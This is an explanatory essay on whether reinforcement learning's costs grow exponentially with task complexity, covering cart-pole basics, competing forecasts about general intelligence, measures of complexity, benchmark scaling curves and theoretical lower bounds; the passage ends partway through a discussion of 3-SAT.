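# Whether the Costs of Reinforcement Learning Grow Exponentially with Task Complexity

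## Reinforcement learning and the claim about its costs

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries something, receives a number that scores the result, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. The name comes from the psychology of animal learning, where a reinforcement is an event that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done. Barto and Dietterich (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, connect the simplest RL programs to psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1911 "Law of Effect", the principle that a satisfying outcome strengthens the tendency to act in the same way again.

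In the 1980s, RL researchers worked on problems such as keeping a simulated pole upright. Since then, they have used RL to hover helicopters, beat professionals at video games and train language models to reason, using far more data and computing power. How fast these requirements grow with task difficulty matters well outside the field, because people use the answer to forecast AI as a whole. Some conclude that the requirements grow exponentially and will stop RL long before it produces anything like general intelligence. Others look at RL's successes and expect more.

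### A cart and a pole

In *Strategy Learning with Multilayer Connectionist Representations*, Anderson (1987) gave a small neural network the task of balancing a pole on a simulated cart. The cart moves along a short straight track, and a hinge lets the pole tip only left or right. The pole falls unless the network keeps nudging the cart underneath it, as a person does when balancing a broom on an open palm. This task can be used to introduce nearly all the vocabulary that RL needs.

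The *state* consists of four numbers, so the state dimension is four. They give the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and how fast that angle is changing. The *action* is a push of fixed strength to the left or right; Anderson did not allow the program to skip a push. After each push the program sees the new state and a *reward*. The reward is 0 while the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 metres of the middle of the track, and −1 when either goes past its limit. One push, with the state and reward that follow it, is one *interaction* (researchers also say *sample*). An *episode* is one complete attempt, which here runs from a random starting position to failure.

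The *policy* is the rule by which the system picks its actions. Anderson's policy was a network that turned the state into a probability of pushing right. Its first pushes were random, and random pushing keeps the pole up for only about 12 steps on average. Learning means changing the policy so as to raise the total reward. Many versions of RL, Anderson's among them, give later rewards less weight than earlier ones, so that the quantity to maximise is

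r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. Anderson set γ to 0.9. A failure ten steps further off then weighs about a third as much (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and a controller that maximises the sum will put off the fall for as long as it can.

The difficulty is the delay between a bad push and the failure it causes. By the time the pole passes 12 degrees, it may have been beyond saving for several pushes, and the push that caused the problem came even earlier. The *horizon* is the number of decisions between an action and the reward that depends on it. The longer the horizon, the harder it is to work out which action caused the outcome. Sutton and Barto, two founders of modern RL who wrote about pole balancing with Oliver Selfridge in 1985, called this "a genuinely difficult credit-assignment problem".

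Anderson handled the delay with a second network, which learned to predict failure. Call its prediction v: close to 0 for a safe state and close to −1 when a fall is imminent. After each push the program computed

reward + γ × v(new state) − v(old state)

and a positive result counted in the push's favour. Suppose a push takes the pole from a state with v = −0.6 to one with v = −0.3. Nothing has fallen, so the reward is 0 and the sum comes to 0 − 0.27 + 0.6 = 0.33. The program makes that push a little more probable the next time it meets a similar state. In this way a single signal at the end of an episode gradually spreads back to the decisions that led to it. Early in training the predictions are themselves wrong, and the program often credits or blames the wrong push. Anderson's network failed about 8,000 times per run on average, and by the end it was keeping the pole up for some 24 minutes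 of simulated time.

A system's *sample complexity* is the number of interactions it needs to reach a given level of performance. It depends partly on the reward. Anderson notes that a designer could also reward the program for every step on which the pole stands near vertical. This would be a *dense reward*, which gives credit for partial progress. An *outcome reward* is given once, at the end of the episode, based on success or failure.

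### Other ways to learn, and the case of language models

Most machine learning is supervised, meaning that a teacher supplies the right answer for every training case and the system learns to reproduce those answers and extend them to new cases. For the pole, that would take a long list of states with the correct push for each, which Anderson did not have. Barto and Dietterich illustrate the difference with someone hunting for a mobile phone signal. Each reading of the signal bar shows how good the present spot is, but not where the best spot is or even which way to walk, so the person has to wander about and compare. This exploration takes extra interactions, because finding the better of two options means trying the worse one too. A learner in RL also shapes its own data, because each action affects which states come next. Kober, Bagnell and Peters (2013), in *Reinforcement Learning in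 Robotics*, point out that this difficulty remains even when an expert, such as a human pilot, demonstrates the task. One small mistake takes the learner into situations that the expert never visited, where it makes further mistakes.

Anderson's program had no knowledge of the physics of carts and poles, so it could not predict the effect of a push before making it, and it could not undo a push afterward. Researchers call such methods *model-free*. In *model-based* RL, the system first learns, or its designers give it, a model that predicts the next state from the present state and the action, and it then practises inside the model. A robot can drop a simulated pole thousands of times for each time it drops a real one. This reduces the number of real interactions but requires more computation. In robotics, where every attempt takes time and can break something, this is often worthwhile. Kober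 and colleagues observe that many of the methods that worked on difficult robot tasks were model-based, including one that learned to control a helicopter. However, small errors in the model add up, at least in fast-moving tasks, so a policy that succeeds in the model can fail on the real machine.

Before RL, a language model is a *base model*, a network trained on a huge body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This training resembles supervised learning, because the text itself contains the right answer. In RL, the model receives a problem, say in mathematics, and writes several different answers. A checker, which may be a program that compares the final number with a known solution, scores each answer as right or wrong. The training procedure then changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens in the successful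 answers more probable and those in the failed answers less probable. The process then repeats with new problems.

The terms used for the pole example also apply to language models. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, the policy is the model itself, and an episode is one complete answer. The reward is usually an outcome reward, and in a long answer an early mistake may come thousands of tokens before the score. The score doesn't show which step was wrong, just as the pole's fall doesn't show which push was bad. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, on how training priorities changed. According to Amodei, developers mainly scaled up the text-prediction stage from 2020 to 2023, and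 training models with RL to write out chains of reasoning became a new focus in 2024.

### The pessimistic argument

The case for pessimism begins with the fact that an RL system has to find a good action before it can learn from it. Ackley and Littman (1989), in *Generalization and Scaling in Reinforcement Learning*, put the worry in its simplest form. Suppose the system must answer each question with a string of n zeros and ones, and only one string earns a reward. With no hint about where to look, it will try about half of the 2ⁿ possible strings before it finds the right one. For n = 10 that is roughly 500 attempts, and for n = 20 roughly half a million. Ackley and Littman's own purpose was to show that a network can cut the search when the task has regularities, by applying what it learned on one question to others. The pessimist's general claim is that harder tasks still multiply the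 cost. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Each step up in the complexity of a task multiplies the resources that RL needs to learn it.
2. General intelligence, roughly the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people do, lies many steps above what RL has done so far.
3. Budgets and efficiency cannot grow enough to cover the gap.

Therefore RL will not lead to general intelligence soon.

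The strength of this argument depends on how much each step multiplies the cost and how many steps remain. If each step multiplies the cost by ten and six steps remain, completing them all would cost a million times as much as today's systems. Developers who spent a thousand times more money and made their methods a hundred times more efficient would cover a factor of 100,000, which is still too little. If each step only doubles the cost, the same six steps multiply it by 64, and a much smaller increase in spending would be enough.

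In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord gives the most specific version of the third premise for language models. Ord estimates from benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models that developers typically need 10,000 times more computation in RL training to get the same gain as from 100 times more computation when the finished model answers. Ord argues that such increases were affordable only because RL training started from a very low base, and that they will soon be impractical. Ord concludes, more narrowly than the pessimist, that most further gains from this approach will have to come from letting models reason at greater length, which makes every use of them more expensive.

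An older and broader version of the argument does not depend on RL. Hartmann (2023), in *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, argues that anything that looks like exponential growth eventually runs into limits, and lists computing power, data and algorithms among those that AI will meet quite soon. Hartmann's claim is that AI's progress will not stay exponential, whereas the first premise above is that costs grow exponentially, so a person could accept either claim and reject the other.

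### The optimistic argument

Optimists start from the record. Their argument also has three premises, though its defenders seldom lay them out:

1. RL has mastered a series of ever harder tasks, from balancing a pole to hovering a helicopter, beating experts at games and contributing to research mathematics.
2. The things that drove this progress, chiefly more computing power, more experience and better algorithms, will keep coming.
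3. General intelligence lies further along the same path, with no barrier in between that RL cannot pass.

Therefore the trend will continue, and RL will lead to general intelligence.

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two of the field's best-known researchers, credit human-written data with giving language models their breadth, but predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mostly from experience. This prediction builds on Sutton's 2019 essay about what he called the "bitter lesson" of AI research. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, the essay's central claim was that the biggest advances came from machines with a great deal of computing power and little built-in human knowledge.

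The third premise also has an explicit defence. In "Reward is enough", Silver and colleagues conjectured that building sufficiently good RL agents is a path to artificial general intelligence. Alexander (2021) replied in "Can reinforcement learning learn itself?" by asking whether the rewards of any environment would lead an RL agent to design RL agents. The conjecture has to cover this case because designing RL agents takes intelligence, and if people can do it, a general intelligence should be able to as well.

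Investors have put money behind the optimistic view. Silver's start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, and was valued at $5 billion as of September 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). The valuation reflects what investors expect, but it is not evidence that the methods will carry over from games to everything else.

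### What would count as evidence

The first pessimistic premise can be tested most directly. Mathematicians can prove how many interactions any algorithm would need on the worst tasks of a given size, although the tasks people care about may be far from the worst. Experimenters can enlarge one task while keeping the method fixed, and plot the resources used against the task's size. Historians can compare the resources that successive systems used, but the algorithms, the computers and the standard of success all changed along with the task between the pole and the helicopter. All three approaches need a measure of complexity, and the conclusion can depend on whether that measure is the state dimension, the horizon or the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

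Assessing the second premise requires placing present systems and general intelligence on the same scale. Results on long, varied tasks help to place present systems. There is no agreement on where general intelligence belongs, so the number of steps between the two is partly a matter of judgement.

Spending plans, chip production and the falling price of a fixed result all bear on whether developers can cover the gap, so they bear on both the pessimists' third premise and the optimists' second. Any evidence that a base model lets RL start with some ability at the task also bears on both premises, because a system that already solves a problem one time in ten has much less searching to do than one that starts with random actions.

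The record of successes supports the optimists' first premise, but it cannot settle the dispute by itself. The record would look just as impressive if every advance had cost a hundred times more than the one before and developers had paid each time, and then the first pessimistic premise would also be true. Predicting future progress from the record therefore requires knowing what each advance cost. The claim that nothing blocks the path to general intelligence needs different evidence, showing that training a model with RL on mathematics and code, where a checker is easy to build, also improves it at work that nobody knows how to score automatically.

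## What exponential in task complexity can mean

The pessimists' first premise is that each step up in complexity multiplies the resources RL needs. This is neither true nor false until someone specifies what counts as a step and which resource to measure, because the same results can show exponential growth under one choice and mild growth under another.

### Exponential growth and power laws

Write n for complexity and C for cost. Growth is *exponential* when

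C = a × bⁿ

where a and b are constants and b is greater than 1. Adding one to n multiplies the cost by b, however large n already was. Growth follows a *power law* when

C = a × nᵏ

where k is also a constant. Now it takes a doubling of n to multiply the cost by a fixed factor, 2ᵏ. If k is 1, the cost is proportional to n and the growth is *linear*. A *polynomial* is a sum of such terms with whole-number powers, for example 3n² + 5n. The term with the highest power outweighs the others once n is large, so polynomial growth ends up behaving like a power law.

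| n | n³ | n¹⁰ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 billion | 1,024 |
| 20 | 8,000 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 1.0 million |
| 40 | 64,000 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 80 | 512,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |

A power law can be far larger than an exponential over the range that matters, although people often use "exponential" to mean "very fast". At n = 10, n¹⁰ is about ten million times as large as 2ⁿ. The exponential becomes larger only near n = 59, and by n = 80 it is more than 100,000 times as large.

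Logarithmic axes, on which equal distances represent multiplication by the same factor, help distinguish exponential growth from a power law. Exponential growth appears as a straight line when only the cost axis is logarithmic, while a power law appears as a straight line with slope k when both axes are.

### Measures that disagree

Researchers use at least six measures of complexity for RL tasks:

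| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | Distinct situations that can arise | 1,024 for ten on-off switches |
| State dimension | Numbers needed to describe one situation | 4 for the cart and pole |
| Horizon | Decisions between an action and its reward | Thousands of tokens in a long answer |
| Chance of a first success | Probability that an untrained system succeeds in one episode | 1 in 1,024 for a secret string of ten zeros and ones |
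| Board size | Points or cells along one side of a game board | 19 for full-size Go |
| Task length | Time a skilled person takes | Two hours for a programming job |

Cost can mean interactions, real-world time, computation or money. Roboticists often care more about saving real-world time than computation because, as Kober and colleagues point out, nobody can speed up a task on a real robot, and in pole balancing a person may have to put the pole back after every fall. The cost in money also depends on prices. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the price of computation was falling by a factor of about 1.4 each year, which would halve it in roughly two years.

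Whether computation grows exponentially with task complexity can depend on how complexity is measured. A planning method called *sparse sampling* takes exponentially more computation as it looks more steps ahead, but the amount doesn't depend on how many states the task has. Using a simulator of the task, it starts from the present state, tries every action, and draws a fixed number of possible next states for each. It then repeats this from each of those states, down to a chosen depth. With two actions and five samples per action, each further step multiplies the number of simulated states by ten, from 1,000 at the third step to a trillion at the twelfth.

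*Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) explains that the number of samples sparse sampling needs per action does not depend on how many states the task has. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) states that the guarantees for sparse sampling are independent of the state dimension but exponential in the horizon. The number of samples therefore grows exponentially with task complexity if complexity means horizon, but does not grow if it means state dimension.

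### Bellman's curse of dimensionality

The best-known claim of exponential cost in this field, the "curse of dimensionality", concerns the state dimension. *The Curse of Dimensionality* (Ellis, 2024) traces the phrase to the preface of Richard Bellman's 1956 technical report on problems with many variables. Bellman founded dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of decisions by working backward from the end.

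The simplest way to handle a continuous state is to divide each variable's range into bins and keep a table with one cell for every combination. With 10 bins per variable, the cart and pole needs 10⁴ = 10,000 cells. A helicopter's state takes at least twelve numbers (three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation), which gives 10¹² cells. At 100 interactions a second, visiting every cell once would take under two minutes for the cart and pole and more than 300 years for the helicopter. Kober and colleagues describe a robot arm that bounces a ball on a racket, whose state has 20 dimensions: an angle and a velocity for each of seven joints, plus the ball's position and velocity in three directions. Visiting all 10²⁰ cells at the same rate would take about 30 billion years.

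Let N be the number of cells and d the state dimension. If the program has to visit each cell once, it makes N visits, which is linear in the number of states. But with 10 bins per variable, N = 10ᵈ, so for the same task and method, the number of visits is exponential in the dimension. With b bins per variable, the number of visits is bᵈ, which for a fixed task is a power law in b. Doubling the bins per variable multiplies the number of visits by 2⁴ = 16 for the cart and pole, and by 2¹² = 4,096 for the helicopter.

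Ellis shows how quickly the number of possible states outgrows an ordinary amount of data. One rule of thumb in machine learning is to collect 10 to 20 observations per variable. At 16 per variable, four on-off variables have 64 observations for 16 possible states, an average of four per state. Sixteen variables have 256 observations for 65,536 states, so at least 255 of every 256 states go unobserved.

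This arithmetic gives the cost of filling in a table, which other methods may avoid. Anderson's network, for instance, applied what it learned in one state to similar ones. But according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Curse of dimension*, mathematicians have proved that the cost of even the best algorithm grows exponentially with dimension for numerical integration and for global optimisation, the search for the lowest point of a function that may have many valleys. The curse does not hold for convex optimisation, where any valley the algorithm reaches is the lowest. So the number of variables alone can't tell us whether the cost of an RL task must grow exponentially.

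The number of dimensions also depends on how the engineer describes the task. Kober and colleagues note that the ball-bouncing task becomes simpler if the program controls the racket and a lower-level controller works out the joint movements. If a robot's motors respond late, the engineer may have to include the robot's recent actions in the state, which adds dimensions even though the task is the same.

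### Hours and doublings

The choice of measure matters just as much for task length, now a common yardstick for language models. Suppose that each doubling of task length multiplies the cost of training by four. After m doublings the cost has risen by a factor of 4ᵐ, which is exponential in the number of doublings. But the length L has risen by a factor of 2ᵐ, and 4ᵐ = (2ᵐ)², so the cost is proportional to L², which is a power law. In general, a factor of f per doubling gives a power law with exponent log₂ f. Even a tenfold increase per doubling gives an exponent of about 3.3.

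The distinction has a large effect on forecasts. A working month is about 160 hours, a little over seven doublings from a one-hour task. If the cost quadruples with each doubling of task length, a system that can do month-long tasks costs 160² = 25,600 times as much as one that can do hour-long tasks. If the cost only doubled, but with every added *hour*, the factor would be 2¹⁵⁹, or about 10⁴⁸. The pessimists' second premise, that many steps remain, must therefore use the same unit of step as the first. Applying the per-doubling multiplier once for every added hour gives an absurdly high cost.

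Both kinds of growth can appear for the same tasks, depending on what the developer pays for. *Agent economics*, a rough model of what AI agents cost to use, assumes a fixed agent whose chance of success halves with each fixed increase in task length. If that increase is one hour, a one-hour task takes two attempts on average and a ten-hour task takes 1,024. The cost per success therefore grows exponentially with task length, whereas a human worker's pay grows in proportion to it.

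A developer could instead train a better model. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect in a simple case. If a task has n steps that each fail independently with a small probability ε, the chance of finishing is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the system succeeds half the time on tasks of about 0.69/ε steps. Halving the error rate doubles that length. Error rates tend to fall as a power of training computation, so the achievable length rises as a power of it too. The number of attempts a fixed system needs therefore grows exponentially with task length, while the training computation needed to handle longer tasks grows as a power of their length.

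Growth over time is easy to confuse with either of these. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the computation used to train leading language models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2 (2019). That growth was exponential in *time*, but so was the growth in the length of tasks that models could do. When two quantities both grow exponentially in time, each is a power law in the other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) found that OpenAI's research computation and the task length its models could handle grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which would make the relation between them roughly linear. Methods also improved over those years, so this doesn't show how much computation longer tasks would have required with any one method.

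### Straight lines on benchmark charts

Developers often plot a model's benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of problems it solves, against the logarithm of the computation used, as OpenAI did for its reasoning models. When the plot is a straight line, each additional percentage point multiplies the computation required by a constant. If a tenfold increase in computation adds 20 points, going from 20% to 80% takes 1,000 times the computation, and each point takes about 12% more than the one before. Forethought warns that such charts make progress look better than it is, because each equal step along the horizontal axis costs more than the last.

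The arithmetic is right, but a percentage point isn't a natural unit of difficulty. The score cannot exceed 100, so the line has to bend. Forethought observes that results from running a model many times look straight only between about 20% and 80%, and form an S-shaped curve over a wider range. Fogelson and colleagues study scores near the top using an idealised model in which one wrong token spoils the answer. Using a standard formula for how text prediction improves with training, they calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much computation. Going from 90% to 95% correct would therefore multiply the computation by about 90, and going from 95% to 97.5% would multiply it by about 90 again. Computation grows faster than exponentially with the score, but only as a power law in the number of problems the model attempts per mistake, which doubles at each step.

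The mix of problems in a benchmark also affects the shape of the curve. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied language models that made repeated attempts at 128 mathematics problems, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. The measured failure rate on individual problems did fall exponentially, but the average over the whole set fell only as a power law.

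The reason is that a few very hard problems account for most of the remaining failures. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. On a single problem with p = 0.5, nine attempts bring the chance of failure down to 0.2%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same result for any set in which the number of very hard problems follows a power law. These findings concern computation spent on answering, not on RL training, but they show that a benchmark's failure rate can follow a power law even when the failure rate on every problem in it falls exponentially.

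Games have the same ambiguity. The difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds that one beats the other, and a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points with each tenfold increase in computation, the computation it needs grows exponentially with its Elo rating. But its odds of beating a fixed opponent also rise tenfold each time, so the computation is proportional to those odds. Its win rate against an opponent that was its equal at the start goes from 50% to 91%, 99% and then 99.9%, so by that measure its progress appears to stall. Fogelson and colleagues note that researchers have found Elo rising linearly with the logarithm of training computation in several board games, including Hex, and that this amounts to a power law in playing strength.

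The right scale depends on what the user wants. Fogelson and colleagues contrast an engineer who checks a coding agent's work every few hours, and so wants high accuracy over that interval, with one who wants the agent to work alone for as long as possible. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the length of time an agent can work alone has no upper limit. The choice of scale also matters when comparing cost with value. A reader in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* interprets OpenAI as arguing that costs rise exponentially but so does the value delivered. If both are exponential in the score, cost follows a power law in value, and whether the spending is worthwhile depends on the exponent.

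### A test for claims of exponential cost

A claim that RL's costs grow exponentially with complexity should meet three conditions.

1. **Name both measures.** "Interactions grow exponentially with the state dimension" is a claim that someone can check. "Harder tasks cost exponentially more" is not.

2. **Hold the method fixed.** Otherwise the curve mixes the difficulty of the tasks with the progress of the field. A better method may only slow the exponential. Alpha-beta pruning, which lets a game program skip moves that cannot affect its choice, can halve the exponent, so that a search of 36⁴ positions (about 1.7 million) shrinks to 36² (1,296), but the cost still multiplies with depth. Other methods change the type of growth. Rust (1997), in *Using Randomization to Break the Curse of Dimensionality*, proved that algorithms using random samples escape the curse for one class of decision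 problems. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman replaced the branching tree of sparse sampling with a single shared set of sampled states at each step, against which the program evaluates all its candidate actions. Their guarantees are polynomial in the horizon, provided among other things that the states different actions lead to overlap enough for the samples to be shared. A claim about *every possible* method needs a proof, since no experiment can try them all.

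3. **Cover a wide enough range to exclude a steep power law.** Suppose that the cost rises 1,024-fold as complexity goes from 10 to 20. Both 2ⁿ and n¹⁰ fit those two points exactly. At n = 15 they predict increases of 32-fold and 58-fold, a gap that noisy results could easily hide. At n = 40 they predict about a billion and about a million. Power laws this steep do occur. Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, marks the point where spending more on an agent's answers has nearly stopped helping as the one where a 10% increase in cost extends the achievable task length by only 1%. If that rate held, doubling the length would cost 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much.

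Whitfill and colleagues come close to meeting all three conditions, for a claim of power-law growth. They measured training computation and the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers had kept the training method nearly constant, and the data cover about four orders of magnitude of computation. On a log-log plot, the points lay close to straight lines of similar slope, though the lines flattened somewhat at the top. They suggest that this is partly because the larger Llama models had more parameters but no more training text, and correcting for this improved the fit. They inferred most of the task lengths from other benchmarks and do not regard the evidence as decisive. Their computation figures also cover the training of the whole model, so the result does not isolate the computation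 used for RL.

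## What has been proved about the hardest cases

Theorists have proved upper and lower bounds on how many interactions RL needs. An *upper bound* is a number of interactions that is enough for some method on every task, while a *lower bound* is a number that every method needs on at least one task. Some of these bounds are linear and some exponential, depending on what the program can observe and what information it is given in advance.

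### When a program can list every state

In a task where nothing is random, trying an action once in a given state shows what it does there. A method called R-MAX assumes that every untried action leads to the highest possible reward, and plans the best route on that assumption. If the route contains an untried action, following it yields new information. If it doesn't, the route must be the best available, because no other route looked better even when its untried actions were assumed to be as good as possible. With S states and A actions, there are only S × A pairs of state and action to try, and each episode tries at least one new pair until the program has found the best route. Each episode has H steps, where H is called the horizon because a reward can come at most H steps after the action that earned it. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*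 (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) therefore gives the bound as S × A × H interactions.

If each action always has the same outcome, a task with 1,000 states, four actions and 50 steps per episode takes 200,000 interactions, and doubling any of the three numbers doubles the total. A longer horizon adds interactions only because each episode contains more steps. When outcomes are random, the program has to repeat each action to learn the odds, but theorists have proved that the number of episodes needed still hardly depends on the horizon. If the total reward in an episode cannot exceed 1, that number grows no faster than a power of the horizon's logarithm.

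These bounds can still be very large because they depend on S, which grows exponentially with the state dimension, as in the helicopter example with its 10¹² cells. S can also be exponential in the horizon. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every RL method there is a task without any randomness on which it needs at least H × (Aᴴ/2 − 1) interactions, rounding Aᴴ/2 up. Only one of that task's Aᴴ action sequences earns a reward, as with Ackley and Littman's secret string. With four actions and 50 steps, the minimum is about 3 × 10³¹ interactions.

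This doesn't contradict the R-MAX bound, because in the worst case every sequence of actions leads to a different state, so S is itself enormous. If the program could observe whether all its choices so far were right, the same 50-step lock would have only about 51 states, and R-MAX would open it within about 200 episodes.

### When the program has to generalise

Most interesting tasks have too many states to list, so the program has to apply what it learns in one state to others. A common approach is to describe each pair of state and action by d numbers called *features*. (From here on d counts features, not state variables.) For the cart and pole, one feature might be the pole's angle, with its sign reversed for a push to the left. The *value* of an action is the total reward that the program can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. The simplest useful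 assumption is that the value is a weighted sum of the features:

value = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_dφ_d

where the φs are the known features and the ws are unknown weights, the same for every state. A program that knew the weights could work out the value of every action and pick the highest.

In supervised learning, this assumption makes a problem easy. Without noise, d suitable examples give d equations that determine the d weights, and noise raises the number of examples needed only moderately. Theorists hoped that good features would similarly help in RL by removing the exponential dependence on the horizon H that sparse sampling still had, so that the number of samples needed would be polynomial in d and H.

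Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, proved that they do not. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the mathematical form of an RL task.) Their planner has large advantages over an ordinary RL program. It has a simulator in which it can jump to any state, try any action and see the reward and the next state. It knows all the features, and it knows that the weighted-sum formula holds exactly. It only has to find a good action for one state. Even so, a planner that works on every such task must make at least

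min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2ᴴ))

queries to the simulator, where Ω(x) means at least some positive constant times x.

The construction that proves this uses a fact of geometry. In d dimensions, at most d directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with d. Weisz and colleagues take a set of these almost perpendicular directions, give every state one action for each, and choose one direction as the secret vector of weights. An action's value depends on how closely its direction matches the secret one, so one action stands out and the rest have nearly equal values. A planner that tries a wrong action therefore learns almost nothing about which action is right, even though all the values follow the same formula. To find the right action by trial, it has to try a number of actions that grows exponentially with d.

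If the planner instead tries to infer the secret from the rewards, it needs a number of queries exponential in the horizon H. Rewards are random and come only at the last step, where the right action is better than the others by an amount exponentially small in H, and smaller differences take more samples to distinguish from chance. The right action's advantage multiplies with each step back toward the start, so the choice still matters at the beginning of an episode.

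The lower bound is the minimum of two quantities because the planner can use whichever method needs fewer queries. The planner therefore needs exponentially many queries only when there are many features and a long horizon. With a horizon of 10, 2ᴴ is only about a thousand, however many features there are. Weisz and colleagues also prove an upper bound. A standard method, which fits the weights by least squares from the last step backward, comes within δ of the best total reward using about H⁵dᴴ⁺¹/δ² queries. For a horizon of 3, this bound grows as d⁴, a power law whose exponent increases only with the horizon.

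Later work has weakened one objection to the construction, that no real task offers exponentially many actions. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) cites lower bounds exponential in min(d, H) for tasks with only polynomially many actions in d, provided that the program has access to the features only of states it has sampled. If the number of actions is a small constant, an algorithm called TensorPlan needs only polynomially many samples, although the number it needs grows exponentially with the number of actions.

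Randomness matters more. In the tasks that Weisz and colleagues built, only the final reward is random, and the difficulty disappears if that reward is made deterministic too. They cite an earlier theorem by Wen and Van Roy, which shows that a program in a fully deterministic task chooses a suboptimal action at most d times, over any number of episodes. Each exact reward acts like an exact equation for the weights, and d independent equations are enough to determine them.

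A stronger assumption about the features also helps. If a weighted sum of the features gives the value of actions under *every* policy, there are methods that scale polynomially with d and H. The weighted-sum formula above covers only the best possible policy, which is not enough on its own to guarantee polynomial scaling.

### A clear best action

In the tasks above, the best action is barely better than the rest at the last step, which seems to be why it is so hard to find. In *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, Wang, Wang and Kakade (2021) studied tasks where the best action in every state is better than the second-best by at least a fixed amount.

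With a simulator, a fixed gap between the best action and the others keeps the total number of interactions polynomial. The planner can return to the same state and repeat an action until the average result settles, and a moderate number of repetitions is enough to identify the best action. An ordinary RL program has no simulator, so it starts every episode at the beginning and has to reach a state before it can learn anything about it. Wang and colleagues prove that in this setting, some tasks with a fixed gap still take at least 2^(c × min(d, H)) interactions, where c is a positive constant, to find a policy within 0.05 of the best total reward with a probability above 10%.

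The hard task has m ordinary states, m actions numbered to match, and one dead end. Choosing action j in any ordinary state other than j moves the program to state j with a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and otherwise to the dead end. One action is best, but the program isn't told which. It can find out only by taking that action, which is a one-in-m guess, or by reaching the last step without hitting the dead end. Each move sends at least half of the remaining episodes to the dead end, so fewer than one in a million survives 20 moves. A simulator removes this difficulty because it can place the program at the last step.

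The m actions again correspond to almost perpendicular directions. With the constants that Wang and colleagues use, m is e^(d/288), rounded down, where d is the number of features. That gives 2 actions for 288 features, about 22,000 for 2,880, and about 3 × 10⁴³ for 28,800. The growth is exponential, but with only a few hundred features, m is too small for this construction to make the problem hard.

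In practice, some tasks allow a program to return to an earlier state, as a simulator does, and others force it to start over. Nobody can restore the exact moment before a physical robot falls. Many game programs can save and reload a position, and a developer can restart a language model in training from any half-written answer, because the state is just text. Such games and language-model training are therefore closer to the setting in which a clear best action is enough for efficient learning. Wang and colleagues also show that RL without a simulator becomes efficient if the features the program encounters follow a sufficiently well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian, or if the outcomes of good behaviour vary little.

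### Enough data, too much computation

All of these bounds are on the amount of data needed. Even with enough data to determine the best policy, a program may need an impractical amount of computation to find it, much as the printed digits of a sudoku determine the solution without making it obvious.

Kane and colleagues studied a kind of task in which the program's movements are deterministic, the rewards are random, and there are only three actions. The features give both the values of the best actions and the values of the states. Known algorithms can learn such tasks from a number of samples polynomial in d and H. But a 2022 result, on which Kane and colleagues build, showed that even with two actions, no method can solve all such tasks in polynomial time unless NP = RP. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes". RP is the class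 that a randomised algorithm can solve quickly, never wrongly answering "yes" and only sometimes wrongly answering "no". Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ.

In 2023 Kane and colleagues went further and derived an exponential bound by encoding a logic problem called 3-SAT in an RL task. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true or false to v variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or", for example "a or not-b or c". The obvious method is to try all 2ᵛ assignments.

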